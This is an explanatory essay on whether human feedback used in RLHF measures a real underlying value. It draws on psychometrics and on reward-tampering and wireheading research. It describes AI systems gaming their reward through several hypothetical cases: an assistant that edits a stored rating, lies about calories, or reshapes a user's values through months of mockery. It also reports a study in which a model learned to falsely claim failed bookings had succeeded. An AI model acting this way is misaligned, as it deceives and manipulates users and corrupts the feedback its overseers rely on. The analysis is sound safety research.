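# Is there a true value behind human feedback, as there is a world state behind a sensor?

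## Human feedback read as a measurement

Developers train many AI systems, especially chatbots, on human feedback, meaning the ratings, choices and comparisons people give after seeing a system's output. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for one, as is usually the case with tone, tact or helpfulness.

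A common description of the method treats each piece of feedback as a reading from an instrument. The person places a value on an answer. That value is latent, meaning nobody observes it directly, and the click or rating (the report) is a noisy reading of it. On this description, a system that flatters or pressures its raters into giving higher scores distorts the reading, roughly as a hot lamp distorts a thermometer's. Whether the description is right matters for engineering as well as philosophy, because several designs for safe AI aim the system at the value behind the report instead of the report itself, and so depend on that value existing.

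### A small decision problem

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F (about 21°C). The state is the current temperature, and the actions are switching the heater on or off. The reward function turns each state into a number, in this case 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "heater on below 70, off otherwise". The thermostat starts with a more or less random policy, which makes the temperature swing, and settles on a sensible one after many attempts.

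A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, often giving later rewards less weight.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) questions a further assumption of the framework, that a designer can attach rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. The paper separates the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. The two coincide in the textbook thermostat, where the reward depends on the room's temperature, but a real thermostat has only a sensor, so its observed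 reward depends on the sensor's reading.

### From comparisons to a score

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. One of Lambert's examples is a user who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress and then suggests a single quick run-through. Training from human feedback turns people's judgements about such pairs of replies into a reward function.

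Developers begin with a language model that has learned to continue text, and train it on example answers until it reliably responds to questions. Next they show people a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number. Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method the first ChatGPT followed, used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage.

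The reward model usually rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt,

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, and the sigmoid converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being picked, a lead of two points 88%, and a lead of three 95%. Developers infer the scores from people's choices by adjusting the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. If 73 raters in 100 pick the warmer reply, the best fit for that pair scores it about one point higher.

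The data contain only choices, never r itself, so anyone who uses the formula has assumed a hidden score before seeing any comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that the model assumes a latent reward of which only noisy comparisons are visible. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the accompanying belief that each prompt has a fixed probability that one answer beats another, that disagreement among raters is noise around that probability, and that enough labels average the noise away.

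Adding 100 to every hidden score in the formula leaves every predicted choice the same, so comparisons can't fix a zero point, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), states that differences in reward are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine them uniquely, but that absolute levels are not. This alone does little to weaken the comparison with a thermometer, since the zero of the Celsius scale is also a convention.

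The differences between scores must also add up, which is a more demanding restriction. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the formula requires them to choose A over C 88% of the time. Real choices may not follow this rule. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, but the fitting procedure still returns three equal scores, which predict 50% for every pair. The fact that the procedure produces an r is therefore not evidence that anything in the raters corresponds to it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the single reward as a strong assumption for this kind of reason, and adds that annotators may differ from one another in ways that one function cannot faithfully summarise.

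One can use the formula without assuming much about r. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, with the score standing for whatever aspects of the answers the raters were using on the sampled data. Test theory similarly distinguishes a true score, the average of endlessly repeated measurements, from a latent variable that causes the measurements. Under the local-approximation view, r summarizes people's choices and is good for predicting more of them. But this view gives no grounds for saying that a flattering system has corrupted the feedback, because r can summarize choices made after flattery as well as any others. Calling those choices wrong requires a true value, separate from the choices, against which they can be judged.

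In the last stage, developers train the language model to maximise its average score under r, minus a penalty that grows as its answers drift from the original model's. They add the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, and optimising a proxy hard enough produces answers that score well without being good. In the standard set-up, each prompt with its answer is a complete episode, and the answer has no effect on which prompt comes next. The mathematics therefore cannot represent an answer that changes the person who will judge the next one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk include the rater's condition by writing a separate score for each state the rater might be in. They want to find out whether sustained stress at work pushes many raters' choices in the same direction, in which case averaging would not remove the effect. So far they offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it.

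By 2026 this kind of training is one of several components. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Some preference labels now come from AI systems, but people still supply others. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models.

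### A lamp on the sensor

A temperature sensor hangs on the wall of a room at 20 degrees Celsius. Someone points a heat lamp at the sensor, and the reading climbs to 30, though the air in the room is still at about 20. The reading is clearly wrong about the air temperature, by about ten degrees.

Suppose an agent controls both the heater and the lamp. The room is for drying laundry, so the target is 30 degrees, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for every time step at which the sensor reads 30. The heater needs ten steps to warm the room, and the lamp needs one to warm the sensor. Over twenty steps, the agent gets a total reward of 10 if it uses the heater and 19 if it uses only the lamp. A policy that maximises observed reward therefore uses the lamp, which doesn't dry the laundry.

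This is a case of tampering: the agent influences the process that scores it, and the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to track. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds. One is to alter the information that goes into the reward function, as the lamp does. The other is to alter the reward function itself, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it or interfering with the human feedback that trains it.

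### Rats, electrodes and wireheading

AI researchers often call such behaviour wireheading. The word comes from Larry Niven's science fiction of the late 1960s, in which a wirehead is someone with an implant that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centres. Niven was drawing on real experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported in 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*.

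The discovery was an accident. According to Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Olds was in the laboratory one Sunday checking a rat with a newly implanted electrode. He gave it brief shocks with a hand-held button and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. The electrode had missed its target. Olds and Milner never established definitively where it had landed, but *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) notes that x-rays suggested a spot in or near the septal area. The experimenters later kept the rat from food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat could get a shock halfway down the right arm. It ran there, stopped, and never went on to the food.

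Later rats controlled the current themselves. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes a box with a pedal that sent up to half a second of current into the animal's brain. Without current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay under the only opening they could look out of, and five times an hour or less after that. With the electrode in the posterior hypothalamus, rats often pressed it 5,000 times an hour. One animal kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. The results depended on where the electrode was, though retellings tend to have all the rats forgetting to eat and sleep. A rat with its electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24, apparently because it had had enough.

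Olds thought the electrode's current was exciting cells that normally carry the effects of food and sex. If so, the signal usually accompanies something the animal needs, and the electrode supplies only the signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines the analogous problem in machines, wireheading, as a reinforcement learner's incentive to shortcut its reward sensor.

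*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as one part of a wider category, reward hacking. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement, whereas in other reward hacking the reward function correctly measures what its designers built it to measure, but they chose the wrong thing. Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, tries to locate the boundary with an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it seizes the world's barometers and sets them high, builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, or threatens the people who decide on its reward. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be disastrous, but it isn't wireheading, because the pressure really does go up. There is no sharp line between the two kinds of case, since the domes could gradually grow until they merged into one around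 the planet.

By his definition, an agent wireheads when, instead of moving towards some goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that was supposed to measure the goal, and the channel no longer measures it afterwards. As he points out, whether something counts as wireheading depends on the goal. If the goal was only a high number on the barometers, an AI that sets them high has achieved it. His example of threatened people fits the definition easily because the goal there is air pressure, which the threats don't raise. If the goal is whatever those people value, one has to say what they value, independently of what they can be led to say or choose.

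### The sensor picture

The thermometer case is so clear because several things are true of it at once. Written out separately, they are:

1. The quantity exists before and apart from the reading. The room had a temperature before anyone hung a sensor in it.
2. The quantity causes the reading. Had the room been at 23 degrees, an undisturbed sensor would have read 23, and because of the warmer air.
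3. Tampering changes the reading and leaves the quantity alone. The lamp takes the sensor to 30 while the room stays at 20.
4. A second instrument can expose the error. Another thermometer, across the room and out of the lamp's beam, reads 20.

Physical instruments do not always satisfy all four claims. A stopped clock shows the right time twice a day, but the time of day has no effect on where its hands are, so the second claim fails. A cold thermometer in a thimble of hot water cools the water, so measuring changes a real quantity. Intervening on the instrument may also change the quantity, contrary to the third claim. Two sensors under the same lamp will both read 30, so the second instrument has to be out of the lamp's reach.

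To read human feedback as measurement, one needs counterparts of these claims for people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the standard training procedure rests on assumptions close to the first two, namely that each person has a preference about a given response and that the annotation task validly captures it. (They add a third assumption, that pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal.) The other two claims matter once the system can act on the person. Everitt and colleagues mention a conjecture that social media algorithms shift their users' emotional state to collect more "likes". To describe that as tampering with a sensor, one has to hold that the likes went up while what the user values in a feed did not change. One also needs another way to find out what the user values, which the feed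 cannot influence and which would give a different answer from the likes.

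## What it takes for a measurement to have a real quantity behind it

Psychologists who test intelligence or personality can't observe the attribute itself to check their results against it, and neither can anyone who infers a person's values from ratings. Psychometricians, who study how psychological tests work, have long argued about what it means for a test to measure something. They disagree about whether the attribute has to exist apart from the results, and therefore about whether a tampered result is wrong.

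In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman gave the simplest answer, operationalism, which equates the meaning of a concept with the operations used to measure it. On this view, intelligence is whatever an intelligence test yields. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, object that two different tests could then never measure the same thing, so each IQ test would measure a different intelligence. By the same reasoning, a thermometer across the room couldn't correct the one on the wall, because the two would measure different quantities. If a heat lamp made the wall thermometer read 30, that reading would still be correct by definition.

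### The true score

Classical test theory starts from the fact that one person may get different results on different occasions. If X is the result of a single testing, the true score T and the error e are

T = E[X] and e = X − T,

where E[X] is the average that X would have over endless repetitions under the same conditions.

The idea comes from astronomy. Astronomers who measured a planet's position several times got slightly different figures. They reasoned that if many small, independent disturbances caused the differences, the disturbances would cancel out and the average would approach the planet's real position. Their hypothesis that the disturbances were small and independent could have been false.

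People are harder to measure repeatedly because they remember their answers, learn and get tired. Lord and Novick, whose 1968 book is the standard statement of classical test theory, therefore borrowed a thought experiment. Someone repeatedly asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erasing the effects of the question from his mind each time. If he says yes 70% of the time, his true score is 0.7. Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, points out that the astronomers' hypothesis that errors average zero then becomes true by definition for any test, because the true score is the average.

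A true score can therefore exist where there is nothing to measure. Borsboom invents a test in which people say whether they would like to be a military leader, solve an arithmetic problem, and say whether they are over six feet tall. The tester adds up the points and multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. Everyone has a true score on this test, and the test would probably be highly reliable, because results would vary far more between people than between repetitions. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh conclude more generally in *Validity and Truth* that every test measures its own true score perfectly.

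The true score can also differ from a real fact. Suppose a diagnostic procedure detects Alzheimer's disease in 80% of the patients who have it and misses the rest because of random equipment failures. If 1 means having the disease and 0 means not having it, the actual value for a patient with the disease is 1, but that patient's true score is 0.8.

Under the heat lamp, the sensor might read 29.9, then 30.2, then 29.9. The average is 30, so the true score is 30, and the error in each reading is a fraction of a degree. The ten degrees that the lamp added are included in T rather than e, so comparing the readings with the true score can't reveal the tampering.

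The true score T is 20 if the lamp is off for every repetition and 25 if it is on for half of them. Borsboom raises this as a general problem, since the theory has no rule for which circumstances should vary between repetitions and which should stay fixed. There is a good reason to keep the lamp off, because the readings then follow the air temperature, but the definition of T doesn't include air temperature.

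The same thing happens with a rater. Suppose that in January she gives a certain kind of answer an average of 5 out of 10, then works for months with an assistant that flatters her, and by June gives the same kind of answer an average of 8. Forgetting each rating before giving the next would not undo the effect of the flattery, so her true score in June is 8. If she has also become more consistent, her ratings contain less error than before. Comparing the two months shows that her ratings changed, but classical test theory gives no reason to trust January's over June's.

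Medical researchers call a version of this problem response shift. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rates his pain as 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards, but later thinks the first rating should have been 6. His pain fell by three points if we use the original rating, and by one if we use the revised rating. Calling the three-point fall misleading assumes that Bill had a certain amount of pain, and that his way of turning pain into numbers changed independently of it.

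*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term "response shift" to Howard and colleagues, who in 1979 were trying to explain why people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to make them less so, even though they said in interviews that it had helped. The researchers suspected that the programme had changed people's idea of what counts as dogmatic. They proposed asking participants afterwards to rate their earlier selves again, so that both ratings would use the same standard. But that standard is the later one, so if flattery had changed our rater's standard, this procedure would adjust her January ratings to fit her June standard.

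Response shift also includes changes in how much importance people give to different parts of what they are rating. Such a change is a nuisance for a researcher measuring health, but if the researcher is measuring values, it may be a change in the values themselves.

### An attribute that causes the results

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden propose in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. These conditions match the first two claims of the sensor picture. The reading under the lamp is an error by these conditions, because the air did not change. If the rater places a value on the answer apart from what she says about it, and that value stayed the same while her ratings rose, her June ratings are wrong too.

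In their earlier paper, Borsboom and colleagues argue that anyone who talks about error already assumes there is a real quantity behind the measurement. Suppose a psychologist concludes from a test that John is more intelligent than Jane. The statistical model gives a probability that this conclusion is mistaken, but it can only be mistaken if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. Similarly, the word "estimate" makes sense, on their account, only where there is something to estimate. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* relates reward modelling to "latent utility estimation", a phrase that by their argument assumes the utility exists. This is a good argument about what people assume when they speak of errors and estimates, but it gives no evidence that the assumption is true of intelligence or values.

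The causal definition is also lenient. Suppose the lamp adds ten degrees to whatever the sensor would otherwise have read. If the room warms to 23, the reading rises to 33, so the air still causes variation in the readings and the sensor still counts as valid. Borsboom accepts that a biased test can be valid, and calling a test biased presupposes an attribute that it measures.

Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, thinks this condition is too weak. If intelligence has some effect on income, and income on leisure travel, then a survey of leisure travel would count as a valid intelligence test. But hardly any instrument could meet the strictest condition, that every variation in the attribute, and nothing else, changes the result. Larroulet Philippi concludes that validity depends on what the measurement is for. The Hamilton scale for depression has seventeen questions, some about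 sleep. It may work well for comparing depression in two regions, but it can mislead in a drug trial, because a sleeping pill that does nothing for depression would still improve the score.

Ratings might similarly be good enough for comparing ordinary answers but fail once a system trains on them. Considering the purpose of the ratings makes this failure easier to describe. We still need a real attribute, though, because the sleeping pill's success is spurious only if depression is something other than the answers to the questionnaire.

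### Causes and ingredients

In a reflective model, the hidden quantity causes the indicators. Borsboom and colleagues use the example of dominance, which psychologists measure with statements such as "I would make a good military leader" and "I try to control others". Dominant people agree with these more often, and they were dominant before they saw the questionnaire. In a formative model, the indicators make up the quantity. Researchers compute socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise raises someone's status, but a rise in status doesn't cause the pay rise. Borsboom prefers to call the formative case "indexing" and to keep "measurement" for reflective models.

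Some of what we call a person's values fits the reflective model fairly well. Someone who cares about honesty may mark down an untrue answer, return extra change to a shopkeeper and refuse to write a flattering reference. A single concern would explain why these go together, and it would have existed before anyone asked for a rating. An overall verdict on an answer is more like socioeconomic status. The rater notices that the answer is accurate, rather long and kind, and settles on a 7. The 7 need not have existed in her beforehand and caused her to notice these things. A person's values as a whole could be an index of this sort with some reflective parts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' responses often express no genuine preference, and in those cases there may be neither a cause nor any settled ingredients.

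The difference determines whether tampering with the indicators also changes the quantity being measured. Coaching someone to agree with the statements about dominance doesn't make them dominant, but a pay rise does raise their socioeconomic status. If a person's values are made up of their choices, an assistant that changes the choices also changes the values, and the new ratings are correct.

A less demanding kind of realism lies between these two. Borsboom imagines measuring how aggressive Donald Duck is by counting his aggressive acts in five randomly chosen minutes of film. Donald Duck is fictional, but the count still depends on how much aggression there is in his films as a whole. Similarly, a person's value might be a broad pattern in how they choose, and a set of ratings a sample from it. Flattery that affects only the ratings would make the sample misleading. If it changed how the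 person chooses everywhere, it would change the pattern, and the sample would be accurate again.

### What a good fit shows

A model's fit to data is weak evidence that a real quantity produced the data. The Rasch model, a standard model in testing, makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty, using the same sigmoid curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. Wood showed in 1978 that people's coin tosses, treated as answers to test questions, fit the Rasch model perfectly, even though the outcomes don't reflect any ability to toss heads.

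A real quantity may explain why some people score higher than others without being part of the process that produces each person's answers. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He tries some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, remembers Fibonacci, and writes 13. We can describe this process in terms of working memory, long-term memory and insight, but "intelligence" is not a step in it. We can still say that Einstein scored higher than another person because he was more intelligent, but this explains only the difference between them and leaves open how either one reached an answer.

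People differ in height, and a single person can also move along that same dimension. Someone who puts on platform shoes can reach the upper shelf just as a taller person could. Psychologists can't assume that intelligence works this way. Molenaar and colleagues simulated people whose responses had different structures, with one underlying factor for some, two for others, and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the data across people very well, even when most of the individuals had a different structure. Thermometers don't have this problem, because the same physical process produces every reading.

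A reward model scores answers and an intelligence test scores people, but pooling many raters creates a similar gap. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 raters chose the warmer reply, which gives it a lead of about one point. Each rater might pick the warmer reply on 73% of occasions, or 73 of them might always pick it and the other 27 never. If each rater judges the pair once, the data are the same in both cases. In the second case, no individual rater favors the warmer reply by one point, so no rater's choice is a noisy reading of a one-point lead.

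A reward model that accurately predicts new choices has therefore captured how a group of people chooses under the conditions in which the developers collected the data. This is useful and may be all a developer needs, but accurate prediction is not evidence that each rater has the function r inside them, or that r would stay the same if a system tried to influence them.

Fitting a separate model to each rater over time would help with the first problem, and Borsboom and colleagues recommend studying individuals this way. It would not help with the second, because a model that kept learning from our rater would adjust as she moved from 5 to 8 and register no error. Borsboom argues that validating a psychological test requires explaining how the attribute produces the answers, and that no table of correlations can replace this explanation. For a reward model, the equivalent would be explaining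 how something the rater already values leads her to choose one reply over another.

### Scores with no cause behind them

Many respectable scores have no underlying attribute that causes the results. A decathlete's points total, for example, is a sum under agreed rules. It doesn't cause the athlete's performances, and people can use it without worrying about what it really measures. One might say the same of a reward model's score. *Validity and Truth* concludes that neither logic nor evidence forces a choice between theories of measurement, so the choice is partly a matter of convention or purpose. Borsboom had abandoned that conclusion by the time of his dissertation, but someone who only wants a useful summary of people's choices can reasonably accept it.

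The objection works for some kinds of tampering. If a corrupt timekeeper writes down 10.9 seconds for a sprint that took 11.4, the decathlon total is wrong, even though it is only a sum. Likewise, if an agent breaks into the database and changes a rater's 5 to an 8, any score computed from the ratings is wrong. We can say this without assuming a hidden value behind her rating, because it is a fact that she entered a 5.

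Flattering a rater is more like coaching an athlete. If a coach helps a sprinter finish in 10.9 seconds, 10.9 is the correct time. If an assistant flatters a rater until she enters an 8 herself, the 8 is a mistake only if she still holds a value other than 8.

The developers might object to the flattery on other grounds, such as that her ratings no longer predict what other users will choose. They might also forbid flattery outright, as sports authorities forbid certain drugs. A sprinter who runs 10.9 seconds on a banned drug really has run that time, but officials disqualify the result because of how the sprinter achieved it.

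## Altering a sensor and altering a person

Ana uses an AI assistant to plan her dinners. She enjoys food and wants to look after her health, and she rates each week's plan out of 10. The assistant's reward is the rating stored in the app's database. This week's plan is mostly lasagne, at 900 calories a portion, which Ana would rate 5. The assistant could get a 9 for the same plan in three ways:

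- It lets Ana enter her 5, then edits the database to make it a 9.
- It tells Ana that a portion has 500 calories. She believes this and enters a 9.
- Over six months it mocks health advice and praises people who eat whatever they like, until Ana stops caring about her health. She knows about the 900 calories and enters a 9.

Ana gets the same lasagne in each case, so the score rises by four points even though her meals are no better. To call this tampering, we have to say what Ana's ratings were meant to track. The edited 9 is wrong on any reasonable answer, because she typed a 5. The 9 she enters after losing interest in her health is wrong only if her ratings were meant to track what she used to care about.

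### True reward, corruption and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a formal model of agents that receive false rewards. They start from an ordinary Markov decision process and add a corruption function. The true reward Ṙ(s) is a number between 0 and 1 for how good state s is by the designers' intentions. The corruption function C turns it into the number the agent receives, and may do so differently in each state. The observed reward is therefore

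R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1, and elsewhere it leaves the true reward unchanged. The edited database works the same way, since the stored rating is 9 whatever Ana thinks of the lasagne.

An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than it would under the best policy chosen with knowledge of both the true reward and the corruption. Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any policy, some combination of the two makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible for any policy.

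The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose the assistant can spend each of ten weeks either planning meals honestly, for an observed reward of 0.8, or editing the database, for an observed reward of 1. In one possible world, honest planning is truly worth 0.8 and editing is worth 0. In the mirror world, each true reward is 1 minus its original value, so honest planning is worth 0.2 and editing is worth 1. A different corruption function produces the same observed rewards there, so the assistant has no evidence about which world it is in. If it always plans honestly, its regret (the true reward it misses) is 0 in the original world and 8 in the mirror world. If it always edits, its regret is 8 in the original and 0 in the mirror. If it splits the weeks evenly, its regret is 4 in each, and no policy can keep regret below 4 in both.

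The mirror world is absurd, since nobody wants an edited database more than a decent dinner. But we know this from what we know about people, and the assistant could not learn it from the observed rewards alone. Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't help much either. Everitt and colleagues show that if 100 states are open to corruption and at most two are corrupt, an agent that tries to maximise true reward can still miss up to 99% of it in the long run. This is because the agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check the shower's reward against.

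Richer data can solve this problem. The paper describes decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any value. If at most q states give corrupt information, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from more than 2q states, or from a single state that it knows to be safe. Suppose Ana can give her opinion of the lasagne in the app, by phone, by email, on paper and at the table, and the assistant can falsify at most two of these. At least three of the five reports are then correct, and since correct reports agree, the majority is right.

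This works only if the corruption depends on where the agent gets its information. Everitt and colleagues think this assumption is natural for faulty sensors, but they expect errors by the human supervisor to need different assumptions. If Ana has stopped caring about her health, she will give the lasagne a 9 in the app, by phone, by email, on paper and at the table. All five reports are corrupt, and the majority is wrong, if her earlier attitude defines the true reward, but none is corrupt if her present attitude defines it. The mathematics is consistent with both definitions because the model's user has to supply the true reward.

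### Conditions the user takes for granted

In a 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering in terms of the user's assumptions. The user expects certain conditions to hold, and hopes that under them the agent's actual reward function will come to match the intended one. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences that function by making one of these conditions fail. It tampers with the function's input if it changes the relationship between observations and the relevant facts more than the user intended to allow. For example, a robot tampers with the input if it tapes a picture over its camera lens, but not if it turns its head and so changes what the camera shows.

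As they point out, nobody can therefore detect this kind of tampering from a standard Markov decision process alone. The states, actions, probabilities and rewards show only that some actions lead to more reward than others. To detect tampering, one also has to know which part of the world is the scoring process (a few marked tiles in their gridworld of rocks and diamonds) and what the user was assuming about it.

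In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong (2019) gives another case like his barometers, in which an AI tricks a tester into pressing the button that rewards it. This is wireheading if the button was meant to show that the AI was behaving well, but not if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector and the developers just want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave.

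Ana presumably assumes that her assistant won't edit the database or lie about calories. Her assumptions about its influence on her attitudes may be less definite. She might expect it to change her tastes a little, and even hope that it will, without having considered that it might change how much she cares about her health. If she did assume that it would leave her priorities alone, the six months of mockery broke that condition and were tampering, even if her earlier attitude was no truer than her later one. But the definition doesn't settle whether such influence is tampering when users have assumed nothing either way.

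### The sensor picture applied to Ana

In the sensor picture, the quantity exists before the reading and causes it. Tampering changes the reading but not the quantity, and a second instrument can expose the error. The database edit fits this picture if the quantity is just the rating Ana typed, and her memory or a backup copy would expose the change.

The lie about calories makes Ana think well of the plan, and her 9 sincerely expresses that opinion. The lie does not change her concern for her health, which she had before the assistant lied. That concern helps to cause the 9, because she would have given a lower rating to a meal she believed to be unhealthy. The label on the packet can serve as a second instrument, although it measures calories rather than values. Once she reads it, she will probably want to take back the 9 by her own standards. The sensor picture therefore works here as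 long as Ana has a reasonably stable concern for her health, which is a modest assumption about most people.

The mockery is different because it changes the concern itself. Ana's new attitude exists apart from her rating and causes it, so the 9 is both sincere and accurate. Other evidence supports the rating, since she buys more cream, cancels a check-up, and tells her sister that she no longer worries about such things. Her old shopping lists would show that she used to care, but they wouldn't prove her current rating wrong, just as a record of yesterday's temperature doesn't prove today's thermometer reading wrong.

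This is like the heater in the laundry room, not the lamp, because the heater raised the reading by warming the room. But warming the room was the task there, whereas Ana's assistant was supposed to find meals that suited her and instead changed her until the meals did. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a similar process as "preference laundering". After long interaction, a system's own objectives end up in the user's preferences, while the system appears to be serving the user's wishes.

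Some formal models exclude this possibility. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents learning from human feedback with a diagram in which the feedback depends on the agent's past behaviour and on the person's unobserved preferences. The preferences are a single parameter that is the same at every time step, so the agent's actions can affect the feedback but never the preferences. A lie about calories fits into this diagram, but Ana's change of attitude needs a model in which preferences can change over time.

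### Learning, recovery and consent

Suppose Ana had been refusing lasagne because of an eating disorder, and a clinician helped her recover. She now cares less about calories and rates the plan 9. Her ratings have changed just as they did after the assistant's mockery, but few people would call the new ones corrupt, and many would say the old ones were distorted. Ordinary learning can also change what someone values. For example, someone who has to cook with lentils for a month may come to like them. But when a room warms from 20 to 30 degrees, there is no further question of whether the change corrupted or corrected its temperature.

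One response is to limit how much a system may change people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that preference change is natural but is concerned about large or rapid shifts that a system causes, especially if they leave the person worse off. It proposes measuring the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and those under a baseline policy. In education, the baseline might be a human tutor. For Ana, it might be six months with an ordinary cookbook. This measure would flag the mockery, but it would also flag a quick recovery, because it captures only the size of a change. Someone would still have to judge whether the change had left her worse off.

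People can also object to being changed. Ana might say in advance that she doesn't want to be talked out of looking after herself, or find out later what the assistant did and resent it. She might also ask for help in worrying less. Her wishes help determine whether the influence is acceptable, whereas a thermometer has no wishes about the lamp. Her objection doesn't depend on a hidden true value. She can reasonably complain that the assistant manipulated her even if her old attitude was no more correct than her new one, just as someone can object to being pushed into a room they would have been happy to enter. But thorough enough manipulation could also remove her wish to object.

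### The reply that the original value is still the true one

Defenders of the sensor picture may reply that Ana's concern for her health is still her true value and that her new ratings misreport it. They could mean that she still has this concern, and perhaps she would start reading labels again after two weeks without the assistant. If so, her case is like the lamp, because the quantity was there all along and a rating she gave after the break would reveal it. This claim about Ana's psychology could be true, but it assumes that the change was shallow, and it doesn't help in cases where the old concern never comes back.

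The other possibility is that Ana no longer has the concern, but it is still the standard for judging her ratings. Measuring her more carefully couldn't establish this, because it is a claim about which of her values has authority. It assumes that she had a definite value when the assistant started, and that this value outranks any she holds later. It also needs a reason for choosing that date. Diet advertisements might have made her more anxious about calories a month earlier, and it's unclear why the assistant's influence should count as corruption if the advertisements' influence doesn't. For the patient with an eating disorder, the same rule would make her illness the standard.

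We could restrict the rule to changes that the assistant caused. This would allow the clinician's help, but if the assistant had helped with the recovery, the rule would count the recovery as an error. The rule could also do wider harm. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants which aim at a user's currently inferred preferences could anchor people to their past values, and so slow changes in the values of a whole society.

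A developer might still choose to score the assistant by Ana's original attitude, so that it gains nothing by changing her. This may well be a sensible precaution, and it doesn't assume that her original attitude was her true value.

### Language models trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a language model learns when its reward is a user's approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers retrained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. They used 28 kinds of situation and about 128,000 opening prompts, and each conversation lasted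 one or two turns.

In some of these situations, the user asked the model to book a flight or hotel room, for example, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. The false confirmation is the same kind of act as the lie about calories. The user still wants a seat on the plane, and gives a high rating because they falsely believe they have one.

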